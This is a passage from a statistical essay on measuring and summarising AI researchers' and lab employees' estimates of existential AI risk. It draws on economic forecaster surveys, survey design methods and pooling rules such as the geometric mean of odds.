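Public statements can give a very misleading picture of what a company's employees believe, even if everyone is honest. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 600 put the risk at 3%, 300 at 15% and 100 at 50%. The mean is 11.3% and the median 3%. Suppose also that more worried employees are more likely to state their estimates in public, and that 1% of the first group, 5% of the second and 30% of the third do so. Then 6 + 15 + 30 = 51 people speak, with a mean estimate of 34% and a median of 50%. The public would think the typical employee puts the risk at 50%, not 3%.

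If every speaker also understates their estimate, as Coxon describes, and gives half the figure they believe, the public mean falls to 17% and the median to 25%. Both are still too high, even though every statement is now too low. Individuals can therefore understate their fears while the public overestimates the fear inside the company.

Palisade's interviews illustrate the first effect. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article, reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and that safety staff are over-represented. Palisade says the same in its FAQ. It had published 12 of its 22 interviews, and the only interviewee from Anthropic among those 12 had already left the company.

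Resignations can distort a later staff survey, just as drop-out can distort a Delphi study. If 50 of the 100 most worried employees in the example quit, the mean among those who stay drops from 11.3% to 9.3%, and the standard deviation from 14 points to 11. Some worried employees stay. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. People who stay for that reason may come to think the risk is more tractable than they otherwise would, because that belief justifies the job.

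Financial interests also make the statements harder to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to sell shares to the public, and Axios reported that Anthropic's offering could value it at $2 trillion. Some readers took Hubinger's post as a communications blunder, and others as deliberate fear marketing, meant to make the product seem powerful by suggesting it could end the world. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers of her Palisade interview to be suspicious because the company pays her.

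An employee with shares could have a reason to exaggerate the danger, if that makes the technology sound valuable, or to play it down, if the danger might bring regulation or scare investors. Comparing the same employees' anonymous and public estimates could show which motive is stronger. The anonymous estimates should be lower if the marketing theory is right and higher if Coxon is right. Reports of worried staff predate the share sales, which counts a little against the marketing theory. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a government-commissioned report whose co-author said that the level of concern was "difficult to overstate", but that claim came without a distribution of estimates.

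### Questions about capability and policy

Some staff polls ask what AI models can do now or soon, rather than how risky they are. Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, included small staff polls in 2026 on whether a model could replace a junior researcher. METR informally polled 10 to 12 of its staff about time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Someone who believes a model can do a junior researcher's work may still think catastrophe is very unlikely, and someone who thinks the model is useless at research may still fear its successor.

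Polls this small are weak evidence about a whole company. If none of 12 employees thinks that a model can replace a junior researcher, up to 22% of the staff could still think so, even if the 12 were a random sample (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). In practice, the organisers probably ask people who work closely with the model. Such respondents are better informed, but they have also seen the same demonstrations and discussed them with each other, so their answers may contain much less information than 12 independent ones.

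A company's actions can serve as a check on what its staff say. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior technical positions make up a smaller share of the company's hiring than before. By August, its interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Hiring managers put more weight on judgement and autonomy, and less on technical expertise. These findings fit the view that AI can do a growing part of junior research work, but a company may change its hiring for other reasons, and the findings have no direct bearing on anyone's p(doom).

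In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition for a mechanism to slow AI development. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Like answers about the preferred pace of development in AI Impacts' survey, these are views on policy and don't show how likely a person thinks extinction is. A petition is less informative than a poll because it records only agreement, so people who declined to sign can't be distinguished from those who never saw it.

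The summit survey shows how much priorities and risk estimates can differ. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI (−0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2), and only 15% chose technical AI safety research as one of the fields that most needed significantly more resources. These answers don't show that respondents had stopped fearing misaligned AI, because the organisers had asked where *extra* resources should go. One respondent explained that they had therefore favoured whatever seemed most neglected.

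### What an anonymous staff survey would need

To survey staff at the large companies about their beliefs, an organiser would first need a list of whom to ask. Without one, nobody can calculate a response rate or check whether worried people were more willing to reply. A company has such a list, but its employees may not trust it with their answers. An outside organisation can promise confidentiality more credibly, but it has to find the staff and verify their identities.

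AIWI's survey shows how hard it is to do both. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, and AIWI tells people on work computers to switch to a personal device. To keep out impostors, it relies on how it recruits people, trivial questions that only insiders could answer, and a search for inconsistent responses. It promises to collect no metadata, yet also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. AIWI also promises not to rank companies, so nobody can help or hurt their employer by answering. A survey of risk estimates could adopt that rule, but then it couldn't test Coxon's claim about OpenAI and Anthropic.

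Details about respondents are useful to analysts, but they can reveal who gave which answer. Suppose 300 researchers at a company receive the survey and 20% answer. If the organiser publishes results broken down by both team and seniority, with six teams and three levels, each group will contain about three people on average, and their manager may be able to guess who said 70%. Publishing only a comparison of senior and junior staff would be enough to test Marks's claim.

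Respondents can be under some kinds of pressure even when a poll is anonymous. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes an anonymous poll at a talk in which Soares, the president of MIRI, argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered both before and after the talk. Their mean estimate of the risk if companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Their average confidence in that estimate rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 5, with the largest increase among people who had known little about the subject.

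Kestin and Soares acknowledge that respondents may have felt pressure to report more worry after such a talk, and that anonymity can't eliminate this pressure. Without a comparison group, they can't separate its effect from that of persuasion. Confidence ratings should be treated with caution as a measure of knowledge, because an hour with one speaker apparently raised them. The answer options may also have influenced responses, since the middle of the seven was 40–60%, which was also the median before the talk. A staff survey should avoid the weeks after a viral resignation and let people write in a number.

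The organiser should also ask each person what they believe and what they would say if a journalist quoted them by name. The difference between the answers would directly measure the gap that Coxon describes. To correct for departures, the organiser should include people who left in the past year or two. Asking whether respondents own shares in the company would show whether shareholders answer differently, though not whether the shares are the reason.

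Some employees won't trust any promise of secrecy, and for them there is an old method that doesn't require trust, known as randomised response. The organiser asks a yes-or-no question, such as "Do you think the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 is at least 10%?" Each respondent privately tosses a coin. After heads they answer truthfully. After tails they toss again, and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Nobody can hold a "yes" against anyone, because the coin may have dictated it. But the organiser knows that if a share *s* of the staff truly thinks so, the expected share of "yes" answers is

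**(0.5 × *s*) + 0.25.**

If 45% say "yes", the best estimate of *s* is 40%. This estimate is less precise than one from a direct question. With 200 respondents, its standard error is 7 percentage points instead of 3.5.

The organiser can recover the spread of staff estimates by randomly assigning people different thresholds. Suppose an estimated 80% of staff are at or above a threshold of 1%, 40% are at or above 10%, and 10% are at or above 50%. Then the median estimate is between 1% and 10%, and a fifth of staff are below 1%, although no one has revealed their own estimate.

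## What economic surveys learned by asking for whole distributions

Most surveys of AI risk collect one number per question, and it will be decades before anyone knows which answers were right. Economists have had better data. In 1968 the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research began a quarterly survey of professional forecasters in the United States, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs. The European Central Bank (ECB) started a similar survey in 1999 and gets about 60 replies a quarter. In both surveys, forecasters give both a best forecast and a probability distribution for quantities such as next year's inflation. Many of the same people answer quarter after quarter, and the true figure comes out within a year or two. Researchers can therefore check whether forecasters who agree with each other are also confident in their forecasts.

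### From one forecaster's bins to a mean and a variance

The organisers of the US survey used the words "Please indicate what probabilities you would attach to the following possible percentage changes", followed by a list of intervals, or bins, each one percentage point wide. Zarnowitz and Lambros give an example of how someone might have filled in the question about the growth of gross national product (GNP) from 1979 to 1980:

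| Growth | Probability | Midpoint | Probability × midpoint | Probability × squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–12% | 15% | 11.5 | 1.725 | 0.32 |
| 10–11% | 35% | 10.5 | 3.675 | 0.07 |
| 9–10% | 40% | 9.5 | 3.800 | 0.12 |
| 8–9% | 10% | 8.5 | 0.850 | 0.24 |
| Total | 100% | | 10.05 | 0.75 |

This forecaster's mean is 10.05%. The variance is 0.75 plus a correction, because growth could fall anywhere within a bin, not only at its midpoint. If the probability is spread evenly within each bin, the correction is 1/12, or about 0.08, so the variance is 0.83 and the standard deviation is 0.91 points.

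The ECB's inflation question had twelve bins, each half a point wide, between −1% and 5%, with an open bin at each end. Forecasters use nearly six bins on average, so they take the question seriously. But the open bins make it hard to calculate a variance, because the analyst has to decide where the probability in them belongs. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to inflation of 3.5–4%, 30% to 4–4.5%, 30% to 4.5–5%, and 20% to anything above 5%. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) ends the top bin at 10.62%, the highest inflation the euro area has recorded since the survey began, and puts the probability at the midpoint, 7.81%. A 2016 study of the same survey by Joshua Abel and co-authors made the open bin twice as wide as its neighbour, which here would put the midpoint at 5.5%. With every other bin also at its midpoint, the standard deviation is 1.44 points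 under the first method and 0.59 under the second.

The forecaster's quartiles are about 4.1% and 4.9% under either choice, because neither quartile falls in the open bin. An interquartile range is therefore safer than a variance when people put some probability, but less than a quarter, in an open bin.

Zarnowitz and Lambros found that the average best guess was very close to the average mean of the distributions. The match is worse for individuals. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2006), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, found that best guesses about growth and inflation tended to be more optimistic than the centre of the same person's distribution, and that people who gave optimistic guesses in one survey tended to do so in the next. Some of the optimism in a set of best guesses may therefore come from how people choose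 a single number, but an analyst who has only the best guesses can't tell whether it does.

### Five outcomes that the respondent chooses

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta has run the Survey of Business Uncertainty since 2014, together with academics at Stanford and the University of Chicago. It avoids bins altogether. A manager first names five possible growth rates for her own firm's sales over the next year, from a lowest case to a highest case, and then gives each one a probability. Two invented managers might answer like this:

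| Case | Probability (both) | Manager 1 | Manager 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10% | −5% | 1% |
| Low | 20% | 0% | 3% |
| Middle | 40% | 4% | 4% |
| High | 20% | 7% | 4.5% |
| Highest | 10% | 12% | 5% |
| **Expected growth** | | **3.7%** | **3.7%** |
| **Standard deviation** | | **4.4 points** | **1.1 points** |

Both managers are equally optimistic about sales, but the first is four times as uncertain. A single question measures both optimism and uncertainty, and neither can be calculated from the other.

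Because managers choose their own outcomes, the same question works for a start-up that might double its sales and a water company that expects 2% growth. Researchers don't have to assume endpoints for open-ended bins, and there are no preset ranges to suggest which outcomes are normal. But one manager may take "lowest" to mean a bad year and another may take it to mean bankruptcy, so their distributions can differ in width partly because they read the word differently.

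David Altig, Jose Maria Barrero and colleagues, who developed the survey, checked the answers against what happened later. Managers who expected more growth generally got more, and those who reported more uncertainty made larger forecast errors. This is good evidence that people can report their uncertainty meaningfully, at least about their own firm over the next year.

AI Impacts' question about the long-run effect of human-level AI is similar, except that the five outcomes are fixed and respondents supply only the probabilities. The same arithmetic gives each respondent's standard deviation. The two respondents in the first section who both gave a p(doom) of 10% have expected scores of +1.6 and −0.8, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.6, so the more optimistic respondent is less certain.

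### When disagreement follows uncertainty

Many economists have lacked distributions and used the spread of best forecasts as a substitute for uncertainty. Zarnowitz and Lambros could test this with 3,378 distributions, each paired with a best forecast by the same person for the same target. In the 1983 working-paper version of their study, the averages for 1969–81 were:

| Quarters to the end of the target year | GNP growth: disagreement | GNP growth: uncertainty | Correlation | Inflation: disagreement | Inflation: uncertainty | Correlation |
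|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1½ | 0.37 | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.34 | 0.76 | −0.29 |
| 2½ | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 3½ | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 4½ | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

Disagreement here is the standard deviation of forecasters' best forecasts, and uncertainty is the average standard deviation of their individual distributions, both in percentage points. Disagreement was smaller than uncertainty in seven of the eight cases, and less than half as large at the shortest horizon. Using disagreement to measure uncertainty would usually have made forecasters seem surer than they were.

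The correlations show whether disagreement and uncertainty rose and fell together from year to year. Four of the eight are positive and significant at the 10% level, while the other four, including both negative ones, could easily be due to chance. Each correlation uses only 10 to 13 years of data. Even where the correlation was significant, a one-point rise in disagreement went with a rise of only about a fifth of a point in uncertainty, calculated from the correlations and the year-to-year variation that Zarnowitz and Lambros report.

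Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng (2010) worked out when disagreement should be a good substitute. They split each forecaster's error into a part that everyone shares, caused by events nobody foresaw, and a part of her own. The shared part makes everyone unsure but doesn't make their forecasts differ. On average, then:

**individual uncertainty = disagreement + variance of future common shocks**

The first two terms are also variances. Suppose the common shocks have a standard deviation of 0.7 points and each person's own error has one of 0.4. Disagreement is then 0.4 and uncertainty is √(0.49 + 0.16) ≈ 0.8, close to the top row of the table. If people's own errors double to 0.8, disagreement doubles and uncertainty rises to about 1.1. If the common shocks double instead, uncertainty rises to about 1.5 and disagreement doesn't change. Disagreement is therefore a reasonable guide to uncertainty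 in stable times, when the common term hardly changes, but a bad one when the common shocks grow. Lahiri and Sheng found support for this in the distributions from the US survey.

Their formula also implies that the gap should shrink as the target date approaches, because fewer shocks remain, but in the table it grows. Coarse bins may partly explain this. A forecaster who is sure that inflation will be within a quarter of a point of 7% has to split her probability between the bins on either side, which gives a standard deviation of 0.58. Zarnowitz and Lambros also discarded 116 answers that put 100% in one bin, and so lost some of their most confident respondents. But even if all 116 belonged in the top row, restoring them would lower average uncertainty there only from about 0.78 to 0.71, which is still twice the disagreement.

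The formula can't explain the bottom row for GNP growth either, where disagreement is larger than uncertainty. The most likely reason is that forecasters' own distributions were too narrow, as experts' distributions usually are.

### A result that changed when inflation did

Abel and co-authors asked whether uncertainty rises with the level of expected inflation. In 60 rounds of the ECB survey from 1999 to 2013, they found no relationship. Vansteenberghe repeated the analysis, extended it to 2026, and ran a further version with disagreement as a second explanatory variable:

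| Sample | Rounds | Effect of expected inflation, alone | Effect of disagreement, with expected inflation held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abel and co-authors, as published | 60 | −0.097 (0.076) | |
| Vansteenberghe, same period | 60 | +0.038 (0.066) | 0.492 (0.205) |
| Vansteenberghe, to mid-2026 | 110 | +0.299 (0.063) | 0.564 (0.111) |

The figures in brackets are standard errors. When the spread of forecasters' best guesses grew by one point, their individual distributions widened by about half a point, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.8 in the longer sample. Disagreement is therefore informative about uncertainty in the euro area, and more so than it was in the United States in the 1970s. But an analyst who assumes that uncertainty changes as much as disagreement does will overestimate the changes in uncertainty by a factor of about two.

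The effect of expected inflation changed more. The first 60 rounds showed no effect because the average forecast exceeded the ECB's 2% target in only six of them, and never by more than 0.39 percentage points. The effect became clear once the inflation of 2021–23 made expected inflation vary more. Vansteenberghe says that Abel and co-authors were right about their sample, which seems fair. However, the size of the effect depends on the width of that top bin. With the narrower bin that Abel and co-authors used, the coefficient for the full period falls from 0.299 to 0.102, though it is still significant.

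Disagreement can also rise when uncertainty does not. After the Federal Reserve announced a 2% inflation target in 2012, US forecasters disagreed more whenever expected inflation moved away from 2% in either direction, but their individual distributions widened only when it was above 2%. An economist who looked only at disagreement would therefore have reported growing uncertainty in a period of low inflation, even though individual forecasters had not become less certain.

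Among consumers, disagreement and uncertainty have even moved in opposite directions. *Agreed and Disagreed Uncertainty* (Gambetti, Korobilis and colleagues, 2023) uses the University of Michigan's monthly survey, in which people say whether business conditions are better, about the same or worse. Its index of disagreement is 1 − |*b* − *w*|/100, where *b* and *w* are the percentages who say "better" and "worse". If 45% say "better" and 45% say "worse", the index is 1. If a recession moves the answers to 10% and 80%, it falls to 0.3. Between 1978 and 2020, the index tended to be low when standard measures of economic uncertainty were high.

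In their model, larger common shocks raise uncertainty but lower disagreement, while noisier private information raises both. Only uncertainty from common shocks was followed by falls in industrial production and employment. However, their index measures only agreement about direction. Two people who both say "worse" count as agreeing even if one expects a mild slowdown and the other a depression, so the negative correlation doesn't contradict the positive ones among professional forecasters.

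The results also depend on whose disagreement an analyst uses. Claveria (2020), in *Measuring and assessing economic uncertainty*, compared manufacturers and consumers in eleven European countries from 2005 to 2017. Economic growth tended to fall after manufacturers disagreed more than usual, but it rose in most of the countries after consumers did. The two groups' disagreement is therefore unlikely to reflect the same uncertainty.

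### Agreement that comes from old information

Forecasters may agree because they are well informed or because none of them has learned anything for a while. Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha (2026), in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, show how the second kind of agreement arises when a quantity fluctuates around a long-run average. A forecaster who has just seen the latest figure will expect the next one to be close to it. As her information ages, that figure becomes less useful for predicting the next one, and her forecast moves back towards the long-run average. Everyone else's forecast does the same, so the forecasts converge. Meanwhile, each forecaster becomes less sure, because more could have happened since she last looked.

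Let *S* be the quantity's long-run standard deviation and ρ the share of any deviation from the average that survives to the next period. A forecaster whose information is *a* periods old has a variance of *S*²(1 − ρ²ᵃ), which rises with age. If a second forecaster's information is *g* periods older, the expected squared difference between their forecasts is

***S*² × ρ²ᵃ × (1 − ρ²ᵍ),**

which shrinks towards zero as *a* grows. In one of their simulations ρ is 0.85, and new shocks have a standard deviation of 1, which makes *S* about 1.9. With these values, two forecasters whose information is one and three periods old have standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.5, and their forecasts typically differ by 1.1. Nine periods later, if neither has learned anything new, both have a standard deviation of about 1.9 and their forecasts differ by less than 0.3. An observer who sees only the two forecasts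 will think that they have become much better informed.

Shrestha and colleagues call this "stale consensus". It requires a long-run average that forecasters can fall back on when their information is old. If a quantity drifts with no such average, old information makes people less sure but doesn't bring their forecasts closer together.

AI risk has no long-run average in that sense, because nobody has observed a series of AI catastrophes. But people who haven't followed the subject lately may fall back on a number they all remember, such as the 10% that newspapers often quote, which would have a similar effect on the answers. This is a conjecture, but a survey could easily test it by asking when respondents last read anything substantial about AI risk. If people who read something last month disagree more than people who last read something three years ago, the agreement in the second group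 is worth little.

### Five ways to spoil a good question

To measure individual uncertainty, an analyst should calculate each forecaster's variance or interquartile range first and then average the results. Suppose one forecaster is certain inflation will be between 1% and 1.5%, and another is certain it will be between 3% and 3.5%. Each has a standard deviation of about 0.14 percentage points. If the analyst averages their distributions before calculating the spread, the standard deviation is 1.0 percentage points, nearly all of it from the disagreement between the two forecasters.

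Everyone also needs the same bins in every round. The forecaster who was sure to within a quarter of a point got a standard deviation of 0.58 from one-point bins. With bins half as wide, she would get 0.29, and her uncertainty would appear to halve although her beliefs hadn't changed. The organisers of the US survey halved the width of some of their bins in 2014. Vansteenberghe shows in *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* that this accounts for a break in the data that could be mistaken for an effect of the 2012 inflation target. The ECB moved its bins by a quarter of a point at the end of 2024. Leaving out the rounds with the new bins is a simple check, and it made hardly any difference in the replication above (0.290 instead of 0.299). A better check would be to give a random half of the panel the old bins for a few rounds after any change.

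A survey's results can change between rounds because different people answered, even if nobody changed their mind. Many of the 192 people who took part in the first 51 rounds of the US survey answered only occasionally, so Zarnowitz and Lambros kept only the 80 who had answered at least 12 times. This made the rounds more comparable, though the number of these regulars in a round still ranged from 21 to 60. The regulars had also forecast somewhat better than the rest, so the results may not describe the occasional respondents. Comparing only people who answered in both rounds, the remedy for drop-out in a Delphi study, works here too.

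Some people round their answers more coarsely than others. Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari (2010) proposed using all of a person's answers to infer how coarsely she rounds. If she uses only multiples of ten, her "30%" could mean anything from 25% to 35%, but if she elsewhere answers 3% and 17%, she probably means 30%. Rounding matters most near zero. A respondent who thinks in multiples of five has to report a 2% risk as either 0% or 5%, and a surveyor asking about extinction mainly wants to know which of those is closer to the respondent's view.

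Lastly, Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin (1999) argued that many people say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea. Interviewers for the US Health and Retirement Study have asked people who answered 50% whether they thought the chances were about even or were just unsure, and most said they were unsure. In a survey about extinction risk, such answers would raise the average. The mean in AI Impacts' 2023 survey was 16.2%. If five in every hundred respondents said 50% because they had no idea, the mean among the others was 14.4%. An AI survey could ask everyone who answers 50% the same follow-up question, which takes a few seconds.

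### What can be asked about AI

Surveyors can ask about dates and amounts in the same way they ask about inflation. They could ask people to spread 100% probability over the periods in which human-level AI might arrive, or over ranges of annual losses from AI-enabled fraud. A firm could use the five-outcome format to ask its managers how many people they will employ once AI does more of the work.

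The open bin is a bigger problem for arrival dates, because it has to include "never". Suppose a respondent gives 30% to 2027–2030, 40% to the 2030s, 20% to 2040–2060 and 10% to anything later. If the analyst ends the last bin in 2080, the standard deviation is about 13 years. If it ends in 2200, the standard deviation is 29 years. If the respondent means "never" by that last 10%, the standard deviation is undefined. The quartiles, mid-2029 and 2045, are the same in every case, so they are the better summary.

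Horizons also differ. Binder, McElroy and Sheng, in *Term Structure of Uncertainty*, measure individual uncertainty from ECB distributions one to five years ahead. The horizon for a question about 2100 is fifteen times the longest of these, and no economic survey has shown that the widths of people's stated distributions are informative over such a period.

An existential catastrophe is harder again, because it either happens or doesn't, which leaves no range of outcomes to divide into bins. Economists do ask one such yes-or-no question. In the US survey, forecasters give the probability that output will fall in each of the next few quarters. As with p(doom), the answer is a single number that doesn't show how firmly they hold it. But more than 200 quarters have passed since 1968, so an analyst can take all the quarters to which forecasters gave about 10% and check whether output fell in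 about one in ten of them. Estimates of human extinction can't be checked this way because there is no such series of outcomes.

Surveyors could partly get around this by asking a respondent to forecast her own future estimate, which is a number, so she can give a distribution for it. They could ask, "In 2030, once you have seen how the next few years of research turn out, what probability will you give to catastrophe?" and offer bins from 0% to 100%. Ben, from the first section, would put half his probability near 0% and half near 40%, while Ana would put nearly all of hers around 20%. In 2030 the surveyors could ask again and check whether people's estimates changed as much as they expected. That would test how well respondents know their own uncertainty, but not whether their risk estimates are accurate.

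Forecasts of harms that recur every year could be checked sooner. If people forecast next year's losses from AI-enabled fraud each December, the first results would arrive about a year later. Such a track record would be useful, but the ECB's experience is a reason not to rely on it too heavily. Its forecasters had more than twenty years of practice when inflation began rising sharply in 2021. Their average forecast peaked at 5.1%, but inflation reached 10.6%.

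## How to summarise risk estimates without losing the spread

The organisers of an AI risk survey can report much more than a median, even if they collect only one probability per person. Suppose ten people put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 90%. Real surveys have a similar pattern, with many low answers and a few very high ones.

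### Three centres for the same ten answers

The answers add up to 223.1, so their mean is 22.3%. The median is 7.5%, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, 5% and 10%.

Forecasters often prefer a third rule, the geometric mean of odds. The analyst converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), averages the logarithms of the odds, and turns the result back into a probability. With logarithms to base 10, each unit is a factor of ten:

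| Answer | Odds | Logarithm of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | −3.00 |
| 1% | 0.0101 | −2.00 |
| 2% | 0.0204 | −1.69 |
| 5% (two people) | 0.0526 | −1.28 each |
| 10% | 0.1111 | −0.95 |
| 20% | 0.25 | −0.60 |
| 30% | 0.4286 | −0.37 |
| 60% | 1.5 | +0.18 |
| 90% | 9 | +0.95 |

The ten logarithms add up to −10.04 and average −1.004. The pooled odds are therefore 10 to the power of −1.004, or 0.099, and the probability is 0.099/1.099 ≈ 9.0%.

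The three rules react very differently when one person changes their answer:

| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 22.3% | 7.5% | 4.7% |
| 0.1% becomes 0% | 22.3% | 7.5% | 0% |
| 90% becomes 99.9999% | 23.3% | 7.5% | 24.1% |

In log-odds, 0.0001% is about as far below 0.1% as 0.1% is below 50%. In a group of ten, a sceptic with no strong sense of the difference between 0.1% and 0.0001% can therefore almost halve the geometric mean of odds by choosing the smaller number. If one person answers exactly 0%, the mean is zero whatever the other nine answer.

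At least one in twenty of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 answered 0%, so an analyst applying this rule to their answers would have to replace the zeros with another number, and the pooled estimate depends on which number they choose. If the lowest of our ten answers is 0%, replacing it with 1% gives a pooled estimate of 11.1%, and replacing it with 0.01% gives 7.3%.

### What each rule assumes

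The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean. Suppose one of the ten people is right and the others add no information, but you can't tell who is right. Each answer then has a one-in-ten chance of being right, so your probability should be the average, 22.3%. The essay also argues that probabilities are the correct scale for decisions. An official deciding how much to spend on prevention cares about the expected harm, which is proportional to the probability, so changing the lowest answer from 0.1% to 0.0001% should barely affect her decision.

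Means are also consistent across questions. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. The mean for every outcome is 33.3%, and the three means add up to 100%. The geometric mean of odds gives 32.5% for every outcome, which adds up to about 97%. The pooling rule in Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling* rescales the results to add up to 100%. But the estimate for the first outcome is then 32.5% if the analyst pools only "it happens" and "it doesn't", and 33.3% if she pools all three outcomes.

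The mean's weakness is that it can depend heavily on a few high answers, as in the AI Impacts survey. Here the 60% and the 90% supply two-thirds of the total. A reply to the essay gives a more extreme case, in which nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and the tenth puts it at one in ten. The mean is 1%, which makes a cheap ticket seem well worth buying. Another commenter agrees that a trimmed median would be far better there, but describes a second case with similar numbers. Ten people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and say about one in 100 million, while the tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus, and says one in ten. You can't tell from the estimates alone whether the tenth person is badly wrong or better informed than the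 others.

The geometric mean of odds does best when people started from the same beliefs and then saw different evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg illustrate this with two tosses of a coin. You and a colleague both start with a probability of one third for heads-heads, one third for tails-tails, and one sixth for each of the two mixed sequences. You see that the first toss is heads, and your colleague sees that the second is tails. Together, you know that the sequence is heads-tails. Averaging your updated probabilities gives heads-tails only a third. Geometric pooling over the four sequences correctly gives it 100%, because it eliminates every sequence that either of you has ruled out.

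A single zero makes the combined estimate zero. That is right in the coin example, because your colleague has seen something that makes heads-heads impossible. But a survey respondent who gives extinction a 0% chance has probably seen nothing of the kind and just means "very unlikely".

Supporters of the geometric mean also argue that people with extreme estimates tend to know more. A commenter on the essay simulated experts who all watched the same evidence accumulate but stopped at different times. Those who had watched longest usually gave the most extreme probabilities, and averaging log-odds beat averaging probabilities. The essay gives a good counter-example in which two experts predict 20 coin tosses. One gives every possible sequence about one chance in a million, and the other gives 10% to one particular sequence. Only the second expert claims to know something about the result,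 although 10% is a much less extreme probability. Whether AI risk is more like the simulation or the coin tosses depends on the starting point. Someone who thinks that species like ours rarely die out suddenly would consider 20% the bold claim, while someone who expects a more intelligent species to displace a less intelligent one would say the same of 0.1%.

In some cases, every rule of this kind fails. Suppose that two experts start at 50%, find independent evidence, and both move to 25%. Each has found evidence that divides the odds by three, so their combined estimate should be odds of 1 to 9, or 10%. If they had both started at 10% and moved up to 25%, their combined estimate should be 50%. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds are all 25% in both cases. Some forecasters therefore "extremise" a pooled estimate by multiplying its log-odds by a constant. A constant of 1.5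 would turn our 9.0% into 3.0%, and 2.5 would turn it into 0.3%. The right constant depends on how underconfident the group has been in the past, and no group has a track record of forecasting extinction.

The geometric mean has been slightly more accurate than the median or the mean on ordinary questions. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its average squared error was 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. But giving more weight to recent forecasts reduced all three errors by more than switching between the formulas did. An analyst's choice of whose forecasts to include, and how much weight to give them, probably matters more than the choice of formula.

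Few of these questions involved probabilities as low as those some people give for extinction, so I would not choose a method for AI risk based on this small advantage. A report should give both the mean, which is the best single figure for someone who has to act on the panel's advice, and the median, which best describes a typical respondent. A large gap between them shows that the answers are skewed. Anyone who adds the geometric mean of odds should say how they handled answers of zero.

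### Six measures of disagreement

No choice of centre shows how far apart the ten people are. Analysts have several measures for that:

| Measure | Value for the ten answers | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 28.6 points | How far are answers from the mean, if distant ones count extra? |
| Mean absolute deviation | 22.6 points | How far from the mean is an answer on average? |
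| Interquartile range | 2% to 30% | Where is the middle half of the group? |
| 10th to 90th percentile | 0.55% to 75% | Where is everyone except the lowest and highest tenth? |
| Standard deviation of log-odds | A factor of 12 in the odds | By what factor do people typically differ from the centre? |
| Shares at or above 1%, 10% and 50% | 90%, 50% and 20% | How many people think the risk is at least this high? |

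Only the standard deviation can be used in the variance identity. With a mean of 22.3%, the pooled variance is 0.223 × 0.777 ≈ 0.173, of which disagreement contributes 0.286² ≈ 0.082, or 47%. But the standard deviation depends heavily on a single answer of 90%. Without that answer, it falls from 28.6 to 18.5 points, while the interquartile range only moves to 1.5–25%.

With few respondents, the percentiles depend on the formula used. The table puts the 10th percentile halfway between the two lowest answers and the 90th halfway between the two highest. A common spreadsheet formula would give 0.9% and 63%, and an interquartile range of 2.75–27.5%. The shares above a threshold don't require such a formula and are the easiest figures for a non-specialist to understand. But they can change a lot depending on whether answers of exactly 10% are counted, as Bensinger's claim about 80% of researchers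 showed. The analyst should therefore write "10% or more" and choose several thresholds before seeing the data.

Which of two groups looks more divided can depend on whether spread is measured in percentage points or log-odds. At the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study, the concerned participants' estimates ranged from 2.4% to 55%, and the sceptics' from 0.0001% to 2%. In percentage points, the concerned group's range was more than 25 times as wide. In log-odds, the sceptics were more divided, because the odds implied by their highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of about 20,000, compared with about 50 for the concerned group.

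Percentage points are the better scale for most decisions. If a safety measure is worthwhile only when the risk is above 5%, the sceptics would all reject it, while the concerned participants would be divided. Log-odds are better for measuring how much evidence it would take to move one person to another's estimate, because evidence multiplies odds. Moving the least worried sceptic to the most worried sceptic's estimate would take evidence 20,000 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one.

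### What a cumulative plot adds

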